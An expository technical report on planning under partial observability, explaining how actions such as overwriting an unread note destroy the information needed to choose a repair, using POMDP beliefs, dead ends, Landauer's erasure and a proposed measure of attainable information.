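# Actions that destroy the information needed to repair a mistake

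## States, observations and beliefs

Suppose a server starts under only one of eight possible settings, and the only record of the right one is in a text file. A person or program tidying the disk overwrites the file without reading it. The server is undamaged, and anyone who knew the setting could start it within a minute. But nobody knows it, and nothing else on the machine shows which of the eight it is.

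Some actions leave a mistake that a fully informed agent could still repair, but destroy the information needed to choose the right repair. Deleting an unread log can do this, and so can replacing a detailed working record with a summary. Describing such cases requires distinguishing the state of the world from what an agent knows about it. Planning theory, the study of how an agent should choose actions to reach a goal, has made this distinction for decades and supplies most of the vocabulary. In that literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions, whether a person, a robot or a program.

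### What an agent can see and do

A state is a description of the world at one moment, detailed enough that knowing more about the past would not improve a prediction of what happens next. An action may change the state. An observation is information the agent receives afterwards, such as a sensor reading or the text of a file. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) illustrates these terms with an office robot that collects mail. The robot can check for mail only in the mailroom, where its sensor detects waiting mail with probability 0.92 and reports mail in an empty box with probability 0.05. The robot works under partial observability, meaning that it receives observations related to the state but cannot see the state itself.

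The effects of the robot's actions can depend on anything in the state, but the robot must choose those actions using only what it has observed and done so far, which Boutilier and colleagues call the observable history. A policy is a rule for choosing each action based on that history. An instruction such as "Apply the right setting" is not a policy for a robot that does not know which setting is right, because its history is the same in all the cases where the instruction requires different actions.

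The standard formal model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it as a tuple (S, A, T, R, Ω, O), in which

- S is a finite set of states and A a finite set of actions;
- T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′;
- R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s;
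- Ω is a finite set of observations;
- O(s′, a, o) is the probability of observing o after action a has led to state s′.

The agent tries to collect as much reward as it can, with later rewards counting for less. If the only question is whether an agent can bring about some result, a set of goal states can replace the reward function R.

When a single action both displays and erases information, anyone modeling it has to specify whether the agent observes the state before or after the erasure. In the model of Kaelbling and colleagues, the observation depends on the state after the action. In *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions*, Brafman and Shani (2014) use the state just before the action takes effect. An agent that wipes a file would therefore see the old text under Brafman and Shani's convention, but only the wiped file under that of Kaelbling and colleagues.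 Neither convention limits what a model can express, since, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out, the set of states can be enlarged to include the earlier information.

### Beliefs and how they change

A belief is what the agent's history leaves open about the present state. In a POMDP it takes the form of a probability b(s) for every state s. After the agent takes action a and observes o, its new belief b′ is

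b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum runs over all the states the agent might have been in and gives the probability that the action has led to s′. Multiplying by O(s′, a, o) gives more weight to states in which the actual observation was likely. The denominator is the overall probability of that observation and serves only to make the new probabilities add up to one.

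Kaelbling and colleagues give an example with four squares in a row, where the third is the goal. The other three look alike to the agent, which is equally likely to start in any of them. It tries to move east, which succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise sends it west. A move into a wall leaves it where it was.

The agent can reach square 2 only by starting in square 1 and moving as intended, which has probability 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.3. Failed moves from squares 1 and 2 both end in square 1, giving it a total probability of about 0.067. The probabilities for squares 3 and 4 are 0.333 and 0.3. If the agent then fails to see the goal, the probability for square 3 becomes zero, and dividing the other three by their sum gives 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45 for squares 1, 2 and 4.

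There is also a version of belief without probabilities, which keeps only the set of states that remain possible. *Nondeterministic Information Spaces*, a section of Steven LaValle's textbook on planning, defines it as the smallest set in which the present state must lie, given the history. Bonet and Geffner (2019), in *Causal Belief Decomposition for Planning with Sensing*, write the update as two equations, one for the action and one for the observation:

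bₐ = { s′ : s′ ∈ F(a, s) for some s ∈ b }

bₐᵒ = { s ∈ bₐ : o ∈ O(s, a) }

Here F(a, s) is the set of states that can follow when the agent takes action a in state s, and O(s, a) is the set of observations possible when a has led to s. The first equation carries every possible state forward. The second strikes out the states that could not have produced the observation. Applied to the four squares, the two versions give these results:

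| Moment | Probabilities for squares 1 to 4 | Possible squares |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333, 0.333, 0, 0.333 | 1, 2, 4 |
| After moving east, before looking | 0.067, 0.300, 0.333, 0.300 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| After not seeing the goal | 0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450 | 1, 2, 4 |
| After a second move east, still no goal | 0.100, 0.164, 0, 0.736 | 1, 2, 4 |

The probabilities shift towards the right-hand end, but the set of possible states returns to what it was at the start, because a move can always fail. The set is enough to check whether a plan works in every remaining case, but probabilities are needed to work out how likely the agent is to succeed.

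Once a belief has been computed correctly, past actions and observations add nothing more about the current state. Kaelbling and colleagues state this for the probability version. Computing the belief correctly can be hard, though. Bonet and Geffner show that even tracking only the information a planner needs is NP-hard, so no method is likely to be fast on every problem. Brafman and Shani avoid part of the work by storing a description of the initial belief together with the full history, and reasoning backwards through the history whenever their planner needs to check whether something holds. Their agent therefore doesn't need an explicit current belief, but it must have kept this record.

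### Every action also affects what the agent knows

In the planning benchmarks current when Brafman and Shani wrote, each action either changed the world or revealed something about it, but not both. They add that there is no reason for this to hold in general.

Kaelbling and colleagues go further and drop the distinction between acting on the world and gathering information. They argue that, in general, every action both changes the world and affects what the agent knows. In a POMDP, every action therefore has an entry in both the transition function T and the observation function O. For example, a robot that stops to ask for directions uses time and energy, while one that drives forward may learn by crashing that the corridor is a dead end. The agent has to weigh an action's effect on the world together with the information it brings.

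The same model also covers actions that leave an agent knowing less. Boutilier and colleagues note that in some planning systems an action can make a fact unknown. The tiger problem, the best-known small POMDP, includes such an action. An agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Listening gives a reward of −1 and indicates the correct door 85 per cent of the time. Opening the correct door gives +10, and opening the wrong one gives −100. Once the agent opens either door, the problem resets and the tiger is placed behind a door at random, so everything the agent had learned about its position becomes worthless. Kaelbling and colleagues find that an agent with two steps left should never open a door on the first, however sure it is of the tiger's position. The tiger problem differs from the case of the overwritten note in that opening a door changes the hidden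 fact itself, whereas overwriting the note leaves the right setting unchanged.

### Goals, dead ends and restoration

A goal is a condition that holds in some states and fails in others. Reaching the goal means stopping in a state where it holds, not merely passing through one. An agent that sees the full state can stop as soon as it arrives, and many models simply make goal states absorbing, so that the process never leaves them. Under partial observability, an agent can pass through a goal state without knowing it. For example, someone who tries eight unlabelled positions of a switch for a lamp in another room will turn the lamp on at some point and then turn it off again. An agent may also stop in a goal state by luck, without knowing that it is there. By the stricter standard of Brafman and Shani's planner, stopping is successful only when the goal holds in every state of the planner's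 belief.

Some states put the goal out of reach altogether. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, define them for agents that always see the current state. Let P^π(s) be the probability that an agent starting in state s and following policy π ever reaches the goal, and let P\*(s) be the highest value that any policy achieves. A state dead end is a state with

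P\*(s) = 0

The maximum is taken over policies that may use the true state, so even a fully informed agent cannot reach the goal from a state dead end. An aircraft that has crashed in a storm is in such a state. Much of the earlier work on probabilistic planning assumed that the goal was reachable from every state, which excluded crashes by definition.

Under this definition, a state is a dead end only if even the best policy has zero probability of reaching the goal from it. A state from which the best policy succeeds one time in a hundred is not a dead end, and neither is one from which recovery is possible but ruinously expensive. The definition also ignores what the agent knows, so it does not cover belief dead ends. A belief is a belief dead end if no policy is certain to reach the goal from it, although a fully informed agent could reach the goal from every state the belief contains.

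Much of the planning literature on reversibility is about restoration, the kind of recovery that returns to the exact earlier state. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming (2021)* calls an action reversible if all its effects can be undone, and uniformly reversible if the same sequence of actions undoes them no matter which state the agent acted in. For example, turning a dial to zero may be reversible but not uniformly reversible, because the agent can turn the dial back, but how far depends on its earlier position.

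Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, measure the cost of restoring an earlier state separately from the cost of reaching an ordinary goal. In their main example, a shopping agent places an order and then wants to return to the state in which the item was still in the cart. If the order has not shipped, the agent cancels it, searches for the item and adds it to the cart again. Each step costs 1, for a total of 3. If the order has shipped, the agent must return the item at a cost of 10 before searching for it and adding it again, for a total of 12. These totals are minimums. Adding the item can fail if it sells out, and the agent may then have to search and try again any number of times, so the worst-case cost has no upper bound.

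That expense need not matter to the user's goal. If the agent ordered the wrong kettle and the user only wants the right one, ordering the right one is enough, and the wrong one can stay in its box. An agent can thus reach its goal without restoring anything. Restoring an earlier state, even perfectly, doesn't help if the goal was already unreachable from that state.

### The server example

MIT's lecture slides *Discrete partially observable domains* (2025) include an example similar to the overwritten note. A robot in a corridor must choose a side at a junction, where one side holds a reward of 100 and the other a penalty of 100. The robot does not know which is which, but a map elsewhere in the corridor gives the answer with certainty, so a good plan must include a detour to the map. Nothing the robot does can damage the map, whereas the server example adds an action that destroys the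 needed information.

A server runs under exactly one of eight settings, numbered 1 to 8, each equally likely to be the right one. A note records the right number. The agent knows that the note exists and what every action does, but it has not read the note. There is no backup, log or person to ask, so only the note and the server's behaviour depend on which setting is right.

A state has three parts: the right setting k, which never changes; the note, which is either intact or blank; and the server, which is idle, running or destroyed. At the start the note is intact and the server is idle. The agent's initial belief therefore contains eight states, one for each value of k, with a probability of 1/8 each. The actions work as follows:

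| Action | Effect on the world | What the agent observes |
|---|---|---|
| Read the note | None | The number k if the note is intact, otherwise a blank |
| Overwrite the note | The note becomes blank | Nothing, including nothing of the old text |
| Apply setting i (one action for each i from 1 to 8) | If i = k, an idle server starts and a running one keeps running. If i ≠ k, the effect depends on the version | Nothing |
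| Check whether the server runs | None | "Running" or "not running" |

The goal is a running server. The agent may take any number of actions without penalty and may stop at any point. No action repairs a destroyed server.

The example has two versions, which differ only in what a wrong setting does. In the fatal version, applying any setting other than k destroys the server. In the harmless version, doing so leaves an idle server idle and a running server running.

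## When an action destroys information

In the server example, overwriting the note replaces any of eight possible texts with a blank, so eight possible states of the note become one. An action is many-to-one if it turns two or more different states into the same state. Such actions limit what any later procedure can undo.

### Two states that become one

Suppose an action takes two different states, s and t, to the same state u. A repair procedure that chooses its steps based only on the current state starts from u in both cases. If its steps have fixed effects, it does the same things and ends in the same state both times. It therefore cannot restore s in one case and t in the other.

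Randomness does not solve this problem. If the procedure makes random choices, or its steps have random effects, it ends in s with probability p and in t with probability q, where p + q is at most 1. If s and t were equally likely to be the original state, the procedure restores the right one with probability (p + q)/2, which is at most 1/2. If n equally likely states have become one, the limit is 1/n.

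An agent that remembers whether the earlier state was s or t can follow a different procedure for each, provided that both procedures exist. An agent that remembers an unbroken vase may still have no way to mend it. This is consistent with the proof, because an agent's memory can count as part of the state. "u with a memory of s" and "u with a memory of t" are then different states, and the action has not merged them.

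Merging also limits what an agent can find out. If the action produces the same observation from s as from t, later observations cannot help the agent learn which state it was in before the action, because they all come from u and have the same probabilities either way.

People who test circuits and communication protocols have to work within this limit. In *Conformance Testing*, Lee and Yannakakis describe a distinguishing sequence, a series of inputs that produces a different output from every starting state. In their three-state example, applying a and then b produces 01 from state 1, 11 from state 2 and 00 from state 3. The machine can also have a reset that takes it to state 1 from any state. A tester who applies a and b before resetting the machine learns where it started, but one who resets it first always gets 01 and can't learn the starting state, despite knowing the present one.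 For the same reason, the algorithm in *State Identification for Labeled Transition Systems with Inputs and Outputs* (2019) constructs a test of the starting state when every step that separates the candidates is injective, meaning that it sends different candidates to different states.

### Erasing data and saving a history

In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), Landauer argues that many-to-one operations in a computer generate a minimum amount of heat. He calls a device logically irreversible if its output does not determine its input. His main example is an operation that sets a binary element to 1, whatever it held before. He models the element as a particle in one of two wells, the left standing for 0 and the right for 1.

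Someone who knows which side the particle is on can get it to the right without wasting energy. If it is already there, they can leave it alone. If it is on the left, they can push it over the barrier and slow it down on the far side, recovering the energy spent on the push. But these are different routines, and a computer normally does the same thing regardless of the data. Landauer shows that without friction no single force, however it varies over time, can bring the particle to rest on the right from both starting positions. The argument is the merging proof applied to a physical device. If such a force existed, the same motion run backwards would lead from one starting condition to two different places, which the laws of mechanics rule out.

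With friction, one force is enough, and the particle releases its excess energy as heat. The minimum heat released is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joule per erased bit at room temperature, far too little to matter when repairing a server. For repairs, the useful part of Landauer's work is the distinction between operations that preserve their input and those that do not.

Landauer also considered a machine that saves enough of each input to make every step reversible. He argued that it would fill up with unwanted intermediate results, and that preparing blank space for them would require the very erasures it was meant to avoid. Bennett (1973), in *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, found a way to clear the space without erasing anything irreversibly. His machine has two extra tapes, both blank at the start, and works in three stages:

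1. It performs the computation and writes on one tape, the history tape, which operation it used at each step.
2. It copies the output to the other tape, without recording anything in the history.
3. It runs the first stage backwards, removing each record from the history tape as it undoes the corresponding step.

The machine ends with its original input and a copy of the output, and the history tape is blank again.

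The history has to be detailed enough for the present state and the last record to determine the previous state uniquely. Each operation of Bennett's machine applies to one particular symbol, so the operation's number also identifies the symbol it replaced. A log entry containing the note's old text would be enough to meet this standard, but one recording only when someone overwrote the note would not.

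A long computation needs a long history, but Bennett shows that dividing the work into segments can reduce the storage. A job of n steps using s squares of memory needs less than 2√(ns) squares when n is much larger than s. For a million steps on 100 squares, that is fewer than 20,000 squares instead of about a million, though the machine performs every step twice forwards and twice backwards.

Clearing the history loses no information because the machine could produce the same history again from its input. Bennett contrasts this with a tape of random data, which only an irreversible process can erase. The unread note is like the random tape because the agent cannot reproduce its text from any other source. If there were a second copy, deleting one would lose no information, as Bennett points out for duplicate data in general.

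### How much a function loses

The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy. For a quantity X that takes the value x with probability p(x), it is

H(X) = −Σₓ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and its unit is the bit. Eight equally likely settings have an entropy of 3 bits. If a deterministic function f turns X into f(X), its information loss is

H(X) − H(f(X)) = Σₓ p(x) log₂ [ q(f(x)) / p(x) ]

where q(f(x)) is the total probability of all values that f sends to the same result as x. The fraction p(x)/q(f(x)) is the probability of x for someone who has seen only the result. The loss therefore equals H(X | f(X)), the average uncertainty about X that remains after seeing f(X).

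In *A Characterization of Entropy in Terms of Information Loss* (2011), Baez, Fritz and Leinster prove that this is the only measure, apart from the choice of unit, that meets three conditions. When a process has several stages, the total loss must equal the sum of the losses at each stage. If a coin toss decides between two processes, the loss must be the average of their losses, weighted by the coin's probabilities. A small change in the process must make only a small change in the loss.

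An example from Landauer shows how uneven a loss can be. A machine has three binary elements, p, q and r. In one cycle it replaces p and q with the old value of r, and replaces r with 1 if p and q were both 1, or with 0 otherwise. Eight starting combinations become four. Two of the four results have a single possible predecessor, and the other two have three each. If the starting combinations are equally likely, three quarters of the time an observer is left with three candidates, or 1.58 bits of uncertainty, and otherwise with none. The average loss is 1.19 bits. (Landauer's printed figure of 1.18 k, where k is Boltzmann's constant, is this loss in bits; in units of k it should be 0.82.)

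The amount of information lost also depends on how likely each input was beforehand. Baez and colleagues consider a function that sends two points to one. It loses 1 bit if the two points were equally likely, but nothing if one of them had probability 1, because then it is certain which point the result came from.

A more general theorem, the data-processing inequality, covers processes that add randomness. Let I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y), the average amount that Y reveals about X. If someone produces Z from Y alone, with no further access to X, then

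I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

The proof divides what Y and Z together reveal about X in two ways:

I(X; Y, Z) = I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

The term I(X; Z | Y) is zero because Z adds nothing about X once Y is known. Since I(X; Y | Z) cannot be negative, I(X; Z) cannot be larger than I(X; Y). Therefore, a summary or analysis of a log, including a summary of an agent's own history, cannot contain more information about the cause of a fault than the log did.

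The inequality does not apply to someone who can go back to the source. In the harmless version of the server example, the agent can overwrite the note and still find the right setting by trying the possible settings one at a time, because the server's behaviour gives the agent new information.

### Why the agent's present uncertainty is the wrong measure

An agent that has not read the note is 3 bits uncertain about the right setting, both before and after it overwrites the note. Its uncertainty about the note's text falls from 3 bits to 0, because it now knows that the note is blank. Judged by the agent's present beliefs, overwriting the note has therefore increased its information.

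Calculating the information loss for the whole state does not help either, because the loss is zero. Overwriting turns "setting 5, note intact" into "setting 5, note blank", and does the same for the other seven settings, so eight possible states become eight distinct states. Overwriting is still a many-to-one action, since "setting 5, note intact" and "setting 5, note blank" both end as "setting 5, note blank", but this merger has nothing to do with which setting is right. Although the eight possible texts have become one, the setting they recorded still determines how the server behaves, so a fully informed agent could write the number back on the note.

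Useful evidence can raise an agent's uncertainty, so a rise does not show that an action has destroyed information. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent sure that the setting is 1 rather than 2, which leaves it 0.47 bits uncertain. A sensor that is right 90 per cent of the time then indicates 2. The two settings are now equally likely, and the agent's uncertainty has risen to 1 bit.

### Attainable information

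Overwriting the unread note changes what the agent can still find out. A measure of the damage therefore has to count only the observations the agent can still make without ruining the thing it wants to repair. The measure proposed here, attainable information, does not come from the literature, although its parts are standard.

Let K be the repair-relevant fact, the hidden fact on which the choice of the right repair depends. Let m be the agent's memory, meaning whatever it retains of its past actions and observations. Call a policy harmless if, for every state that m leaves possible, it has no chance of taking the world from a state where the goal is reachable to a state dead end. Attainable information is then

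A(m) = max over harmless policies π of [ H(K | m) − H(K | m, O_π) ]

where O_π stands for everything the agent would observe while following π, and H(K | m, O_π) is an average over those observations. In words, A(m) is the most the agent can expect to learn about K without doing harm.

In the fatal version, A(m) is 3 bits while the note is intact and unread, because the agent can read it. A(m) falls to 0 after the agent overwrites the note, because only the server's behaviour still depends on the setting and the agent cannot test a setting without risking the server. If the definition allowed harmful policies, the agent could apply setting 5 and check the result. It would learn 0.54 bits on average but destroy the server in seven cases out of eight. In the harmless version, A(m) is 3 bits both before and after the agent overwrites the note, so by this measure overwriting it destroys no information.

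Overwriting the note is harmless under this definition because a fully informed agent could still start the server. The definition considers only the state of the world, so that A(m) can measure the loss of evidence separately.

A fall in A(m) is not enough to show that an action destroys information, however. Reading the note also reduces it from 3 bits to 0, because the agent then has nothing left to learn. The loss from an action must take into account what the agent learns from it. If m′ is the agent's memory afterwards, the expected loss is

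loss = A(m) − [ H(K | m) − H(K | m′) ] − A(m′)

with the terms in m′ averaged over the possible outcomes. Reading the note gives 3 − 3 − 0 = 0, and overwriting it unread gives 3 − 0 − 0 = 3. An action destroys information for an agent if this loss is greater than zero.

If the agent forgets nothing, a harmless action cannot have a negative loss. "Take this action, then continue in the best harmless way" was already one of the agent's available policies, so A(m) included everything the agent could learn by following it. The formula also works for an agent that forgets. If the agent has read the note and then forgets the number, the term in square brackets is −3, so the loss is 3 bits if the note is gone and 0 if the agent can read it again.

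### Duplicated, hidden and destroyed evidence

The following cases all use the fatal version. The agent learns nothing about the setting from any of the actions, so the loss is the fall in attainable information. In every row except the first, the agent has not yet read the note.

| Situation | Action | Attainable before (bits) | Attainable after (bits) | Loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has read the note and remembers the number | Overwrite the note | 0 | 0 | 0 |
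| The agent can read a second copy | Overwrite the note | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| A log shows only whether the setting is even | Overwrite the note | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| The agent keeps the key | Encrypt the note | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Nobody keeps the key | Encrypt the note | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Only one sensor can read the note | Destroy the sensor | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| A separate file lists last year's visitors | Overwrite that file | 3 | 3 | 0 |

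Evidence is duplicated if the agent can get the same information from another source. When there are two copies of the note, deleting one loses no information, but then deleting the other loses 3 bits. Suppose two cleaning programs each find both copies and then delete a different one at the same moment. Each deletion has a loss of zero when considered separately, but together they lose all 3 bits. The losses add up correctly only if each is calculated from the situation left by the previous deletion.

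A program that judges each file separately can make the opposite mistake with encryption. Suppose the key is a random number from 1 to 8, and the encrypted note contains the sum of the key and the setting, counting from 1 again after 8. Neither the note nor the key alone gives any information about the setting, but together they determine it, so deleting either one loses all 3 bits. The program would judge both files worthless, just as it would judge each of two identical copies indispensable.

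Huffman's *Canonical Forms for Information-Lossless Finite-State Logical Machines* describes machines whose inputs can be worked out by an observer who knows the machine's design, its outputs, and its initial and final states. A complete log of the outputs may therefore not be enough to recover the inputs if nobody recorded the final state.

Evidence is hidden if it still exists but the agent cannot consult it, and destroyed if nothing remains from which even a better-equipped agent could recover it. Losing the only key or breaking the only sensor reduces the agent's attainable information as much as overwriting the note does. Attainable information would return to 3 bits if someone later found the key or replaced the sensor, but a new sensor would not help after the note had been overwritten.

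Whether evidence is destroyed or only hidden depends on which better-equipped agents are worth considering. Landauer accepts that an element just switched to 1 may differ slightly, for a while, from one that was already at 1. If an overwritten file leaves similar traces, a laboratory might be able to read them even though the agent's own tools cannot.

Whether an agent can recover information also depends on its computing power. With an ordinary cipher and a long text, usually only one key produces a readable result, so an agent with unlimited time could find it by trying every key, but a real agent may have no chance of finishing. The maximum in A(m) should therefore range only over policies that the agent has the computing power to carry out.

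### The same loss for different repairs

Whether an action destroys information depends on the repair as well as on the agent and its memory. Suppose an agent can read all three elements of Landauer's three-element machine after the cycle but did not see them before it. If the repair requires the old value of r, the agent has lost nothing, because p and q now both hold it. If the repair requires the old value of p, the agent has lost 0.69 of 1 bit. If the repair requires the starting values of all three elements, the agent has lost the full 1.19 bits.

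The log that shows only whether the setting is even would also be a complete record if the server accepted all the even settings or all the odd ones. If only one of eight settings is right, the log leaves four candidates, and in the fatal version the agent has no harmless way to find out which is right.

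## Beliefs from which success cannot be guaranteed

An agent that has overwritten the note without reading it still has a working repair for every case. If setting 5 is right, for example, applying setting 5 starts the server. But the agent has to pick one of the eight repairs without knowing which case it is in.

### A repair for each state and a repair for all of them

Let P^π(s) be, as before, the probability that an agent starting in state s and following policy π reaches the goal. If b is the agent's belief after it has overwritten the note, it is true that

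for every s in b, there is a policy π with P^π(s) = 1

In the fatal version, where a wrong setting destroys the server, it is false that

there is a policy π such that, for every s in b, P^π(s) = 1

The two statements differ only in the order of "for every" and "there is". When "for every" comes first, the policy can be different for each state, as though someone who knew the state had chosen it. When "there is" comes first, the same policy has to work in every state, though its actions can still depend on what the agent observes. For example, while the note is intact, "read the note and apply the number on it" works in all eight states, although it leads to a different action in each.

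*A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* calls a plan optimistic if it works for at least one possible initial state, and secure if it works for all of them. In its example, a planner has to stack four blocks without knowing where one of them, d, starts. One plan builds the tower only if d starts on block b, so it is optimistic but not secure. Another plan is secure because it works from every permitted arrangement. In the fatal version, overwriting the note leaves the agent with eight optimistic plans and no secure one.

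A belief dead end is a belief for which the upper statement holds and the lower one fails. When actions have random effects, even a fully informed agent may sometimes fail, so the term makes sense only for beliefs in which full information would make success certain. Otherwise, bad luck would count as a lack of evidence. In the examples below, actions have fixed effects unless the text says otherwise.

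### Reaching the goal without knowing it

Brafman and Shani came to belief dead ends while looking for conditions under which their planner is sure to succeed. The planner guesses the true state, plans for it, and plans again when an observation contradicts the guess. They call a problem connected if the goal is reachable from every state the agent can get into, and they give a small example to show that connectedness isn't enough to guarantee success.

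The example has a single proposition p, which the agent cannot observe and whose initial value it does not know. The only action, flip, reverses the value of p, and the goal is that p is true. The goal is never more than one flip away, so the problem is connected. But the agent's belief contains both "p is true" and "p is false" at the start and after any number of flips, so the agent can never know that it has reached the goal.

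Brafman and Shani therefore add a condition on beliefs. Let b(ā, s) be the belief an agent ends up with if it starts with belief b in true state s and carries out the action sequence ā. A problem is belief-connected if, for every belief b that the agent can reach and every state s in b, there is some sequence ā for which the goal holds in every state of b(ā, s). They call a belief a "belief dead end" if the agent cannot get from it to any belief in which every state satisfies the goal.

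Flip is a belief dead end in which nothing was destroyed. The action is not many-to-one, since flipping again restores the earlier state exactly, and there was never any evidence about p to lose. In the terms of the previous section, attainable information is zero from the beginning. An agent can therefore start in a belief dead end as well as enter one by destroying evidence.

The example also shows why the meaning of "reaching the goal" matters. An agent that flips once is certain to have been in a state where p is true, either before or after the flip, so one flip would solve the problem if passing through the goal were enough. If the agent has to stop at the goal and p is true at the start with probability q, its best chance of success is the larger of q and 1 − q, which is 1/2 when the two values of p are equally likely. It has no chance of stopping at the goal and knowing that it has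 done so.

Some models remove the difficulty by making goal states absorbing. *Deterministic POMDPs Revisited* (Bonet, 2009) does this for simplicity in a version of the POMDP with fixed effects and fixed observations. Under this assumption, the flip problem would be easy, because the action would leave p unchanged if it was true and make it true if it was false. After a single flip, the agent would know without observing anything that it had reached the goal.

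Flip would also have become a many-to-one action, and here the merging helps. Bonet shows that when actions have fixed effects, the number of states in a belief never grows. Before any observation, it shrinks only if the action sends two of the possible states to the same state. So an agent without useful observations can become surer of the present state only by merging states, and it can then never find out which of them it started in.

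### Possible success and guaranteed success

A medical example from Brafman and Shani is closer to a case of lost evidence. A patient has exactly one of n diseases. Each disease has its own test, which identifies it with certainty, and its own treatment, which cures it. The agent may apply a treatment only if the patient has the corresponding disease. It must know this beforehand, because it can take an action only if the action's precondition holds in every state of its current belief. The goal is for the patient to have no disease.

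Now suppose the equipment for all n tests is lost before anyone has used it. With two or more diseases still possible, no treatment meets the rule, so the agent can't change the patient's condition or its own belief. This is a strict belief dead end, since no policy has any chance of leading the agent to know that the patient is cured, even though a doctor who knew the disease could cure the patient at once.

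Losing only some of the tests does less harm. If one test is missing, the agent can run all the others and identify the remaining disease by elimination, so success is still guaranteed. If two of ten tests are missing, the agent identifies the disease in eight cases out of ten. In the other two cases, two candidates remain and the agent may not treat either. Success is then possible from the initial belief but no longer guaranteed.

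Brafman and Shani call a belief a dead end only if success is impossible. That initial belief does not qualify, because the agent can still reach a belief in which the patient is certainly cured. Work on probability-one success uses a stricter standard, under which a belief is satisfactory only if some policy reaches the goal with probability 1, so an 80 per cent chance of success is not enough. In this report, the belief with two tests missing is a belief dead end, and the belief with all ten missing is a strict belief dead end.

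The two standards are connected, at least when effects and observations are fixed and the number of possible states is finite. Suppose that none of the beliefs an agent can reach is a dead end in Brafman and Shani's sense. The agent can then always find a possible state for which some plan leads to known success. It tries that plan and, if the plan fails, rules out the state and looks for another. It must eventually run out of wrong guesses, so its success is guaranteed. So whenever success is possible but not guaranteed, the agent can reach a belief from which known success is impossible. In the medical example, that belief contains the two diseases without tests.

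A probability-one result can also depend on what counts as success. If a first visit to a goal state counts, flip passes the test, because one flip makes a visit certain. For an agent that must stop in the goal, such a result holds only if the goal state lasts or the agent can recognise it on arrival.

The requirement that the disease be known before treatment is the modeller's choice. Bonet explains that preconditions let a modeller leave out undesirable situations, such as plugging a 120-volt device into a 240-volt outlet. Without the requirement, an agent that had lost all n tests could still treat the patient. If a wrong treatment were fatal, the agent could guess and be right with probability 1/n. If wrong treatments were harmless, it could give all n treatments, and the patient would certainly recover.

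### The server after the note is gone

In the fatal version of the server example, once the agent has overwritten the note, reading it shows a blank and checking the server shows "not running", whatever the right setting is. The agent therefore knows nothing about k when it first applies a setting. Any setting it applies has a 1/8 chance of starting the server and a 7/8 chance of destroying it. Choosing a setting at random doesn't improve the chance of success, because it averages eight chances that are all 1/8. Overwriting the note has reduced the agent's best chance of success from 1 to 1/8.

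If a log still shows whether the right setting is even, four candidates remain and the best chance is 1/4. More generally, suppose the surviving evidence takes the value y, and let Pr(k, y) be the probability that the right setting is k and the evidence is y. An agent with a single attempt should apply the most probable setting given what it sees, so that

best chance = Σ_y max_k Pr(k, y)

For the log, y is either "even" or "odd", and the largest value of Pr(k, y) is 1/8 in both cases, which gives 1/4.

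Two agents can be missing the same number of bits and still have different best chances of success. An agent that considers four settings equally likely is 2 bits uncertain, and its best chance is 1/4. An agent that gives one setting a probability of 1/2 and four others 1/8 each is also 2 bits uncertain, but its best chance is 1/2.

In the harmless version, the agent can try the settings one at a time and check the server after each attempt. Bonet computes the cost of a policy backwards from the beliefs in which the agent is certain of the goal, either for the worst case or on average. If applying a setting and checking the result together cost 1, and n equally likely settings remain, the costs are

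worst case: V(n) = 1 + V(n − 1)

average: V(n) = 1 + ((n − 1)/n) × V(n − 1)

with V(1) = 1 in both. The solutions are n and (n + 1)/2, so with eight settings the agent needs at most 8 attempts and 4.5 on average. With the log, it needs at most 4 and 2.5 on average. Overwriting the note thus costs the agent some time, but the server will run in the end.

In the harmless version, the agent can guarantee success without the check. A wrong setting leaves a running server running, so an agent that cannot check anything can apply all eight settings in turn and be certain that the server runs, though it will never find out which setting started it. Without the check, overwriting the note destroys 3 bits of attainable information about the setting but doesn't create a belief dead end. Flip is the opposite case, a belief dead end without any loss of information.

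If a wrong setting instead stops a running server without damaging it, trial and error still works with the check, because the agent stops as soon as it sees the server running. Without the check, the agent can apply all eight settings and know that the server ran at some point, but the server ends up running only if the last setting is right, which has probability 1/8. The table gives all the combinations for an agent that has overwritten the note without reading it and has no log.

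| Effect of a wrong setting | Can the agent check the server? | Best chance that the server runs at the end | Best chance that the agent knows it runs | Type of belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroys the server | Yes | 1/8 | 1/8 | Belief dead end |
| Destroys the server | No | 1/8 | 0 | Strict belief dead end |
| Stops a running server | Yes | 1 | 1 | No dead end |
| Stops a running server | No | 1/8 | 0 | Strict belief dead end |
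| None | Yes | 1 | 1 | No dead end |
| None | No | 1 | 1 | No dead end |

In all six rows, the agent has overwritten the same note, and a fully informed agent could start the server at once. Whether losing the note matters depends on what wrong attempts do and what the agent can see afterwards.

### Why trial and error works, and when it stops working

Brafman and Shani prove that their planner always reaches the goal in a belief-connected problem, provided that it keeps a complete account of the states that remain possible. The argument also explains why the agent in the harmless version succeeds:

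1. The planner picks a state s from its belief and finds a plan that would lead to known success if s were the true state.
2. It carries out the plan and compares each observation with the one that s would produce.
3. If every observation matches, the only states left are those that would have produced the same observations. The plan reaches the goal from all of them, so the agent has succeeded and knows it.
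4. If an observation does not match, s cannot be the true state. The planner removes s and any other state that would have produced the expected observations.
5. Because the problem is belief-connected, there is a plan from the smaller belief too, and the planner starts again.

Each failed attempt rules out at least one possible initial state, so the number of attempts cannot exceed the number of states the agent started with. Once only one state is left, the agent faces an ordinary planning problem.

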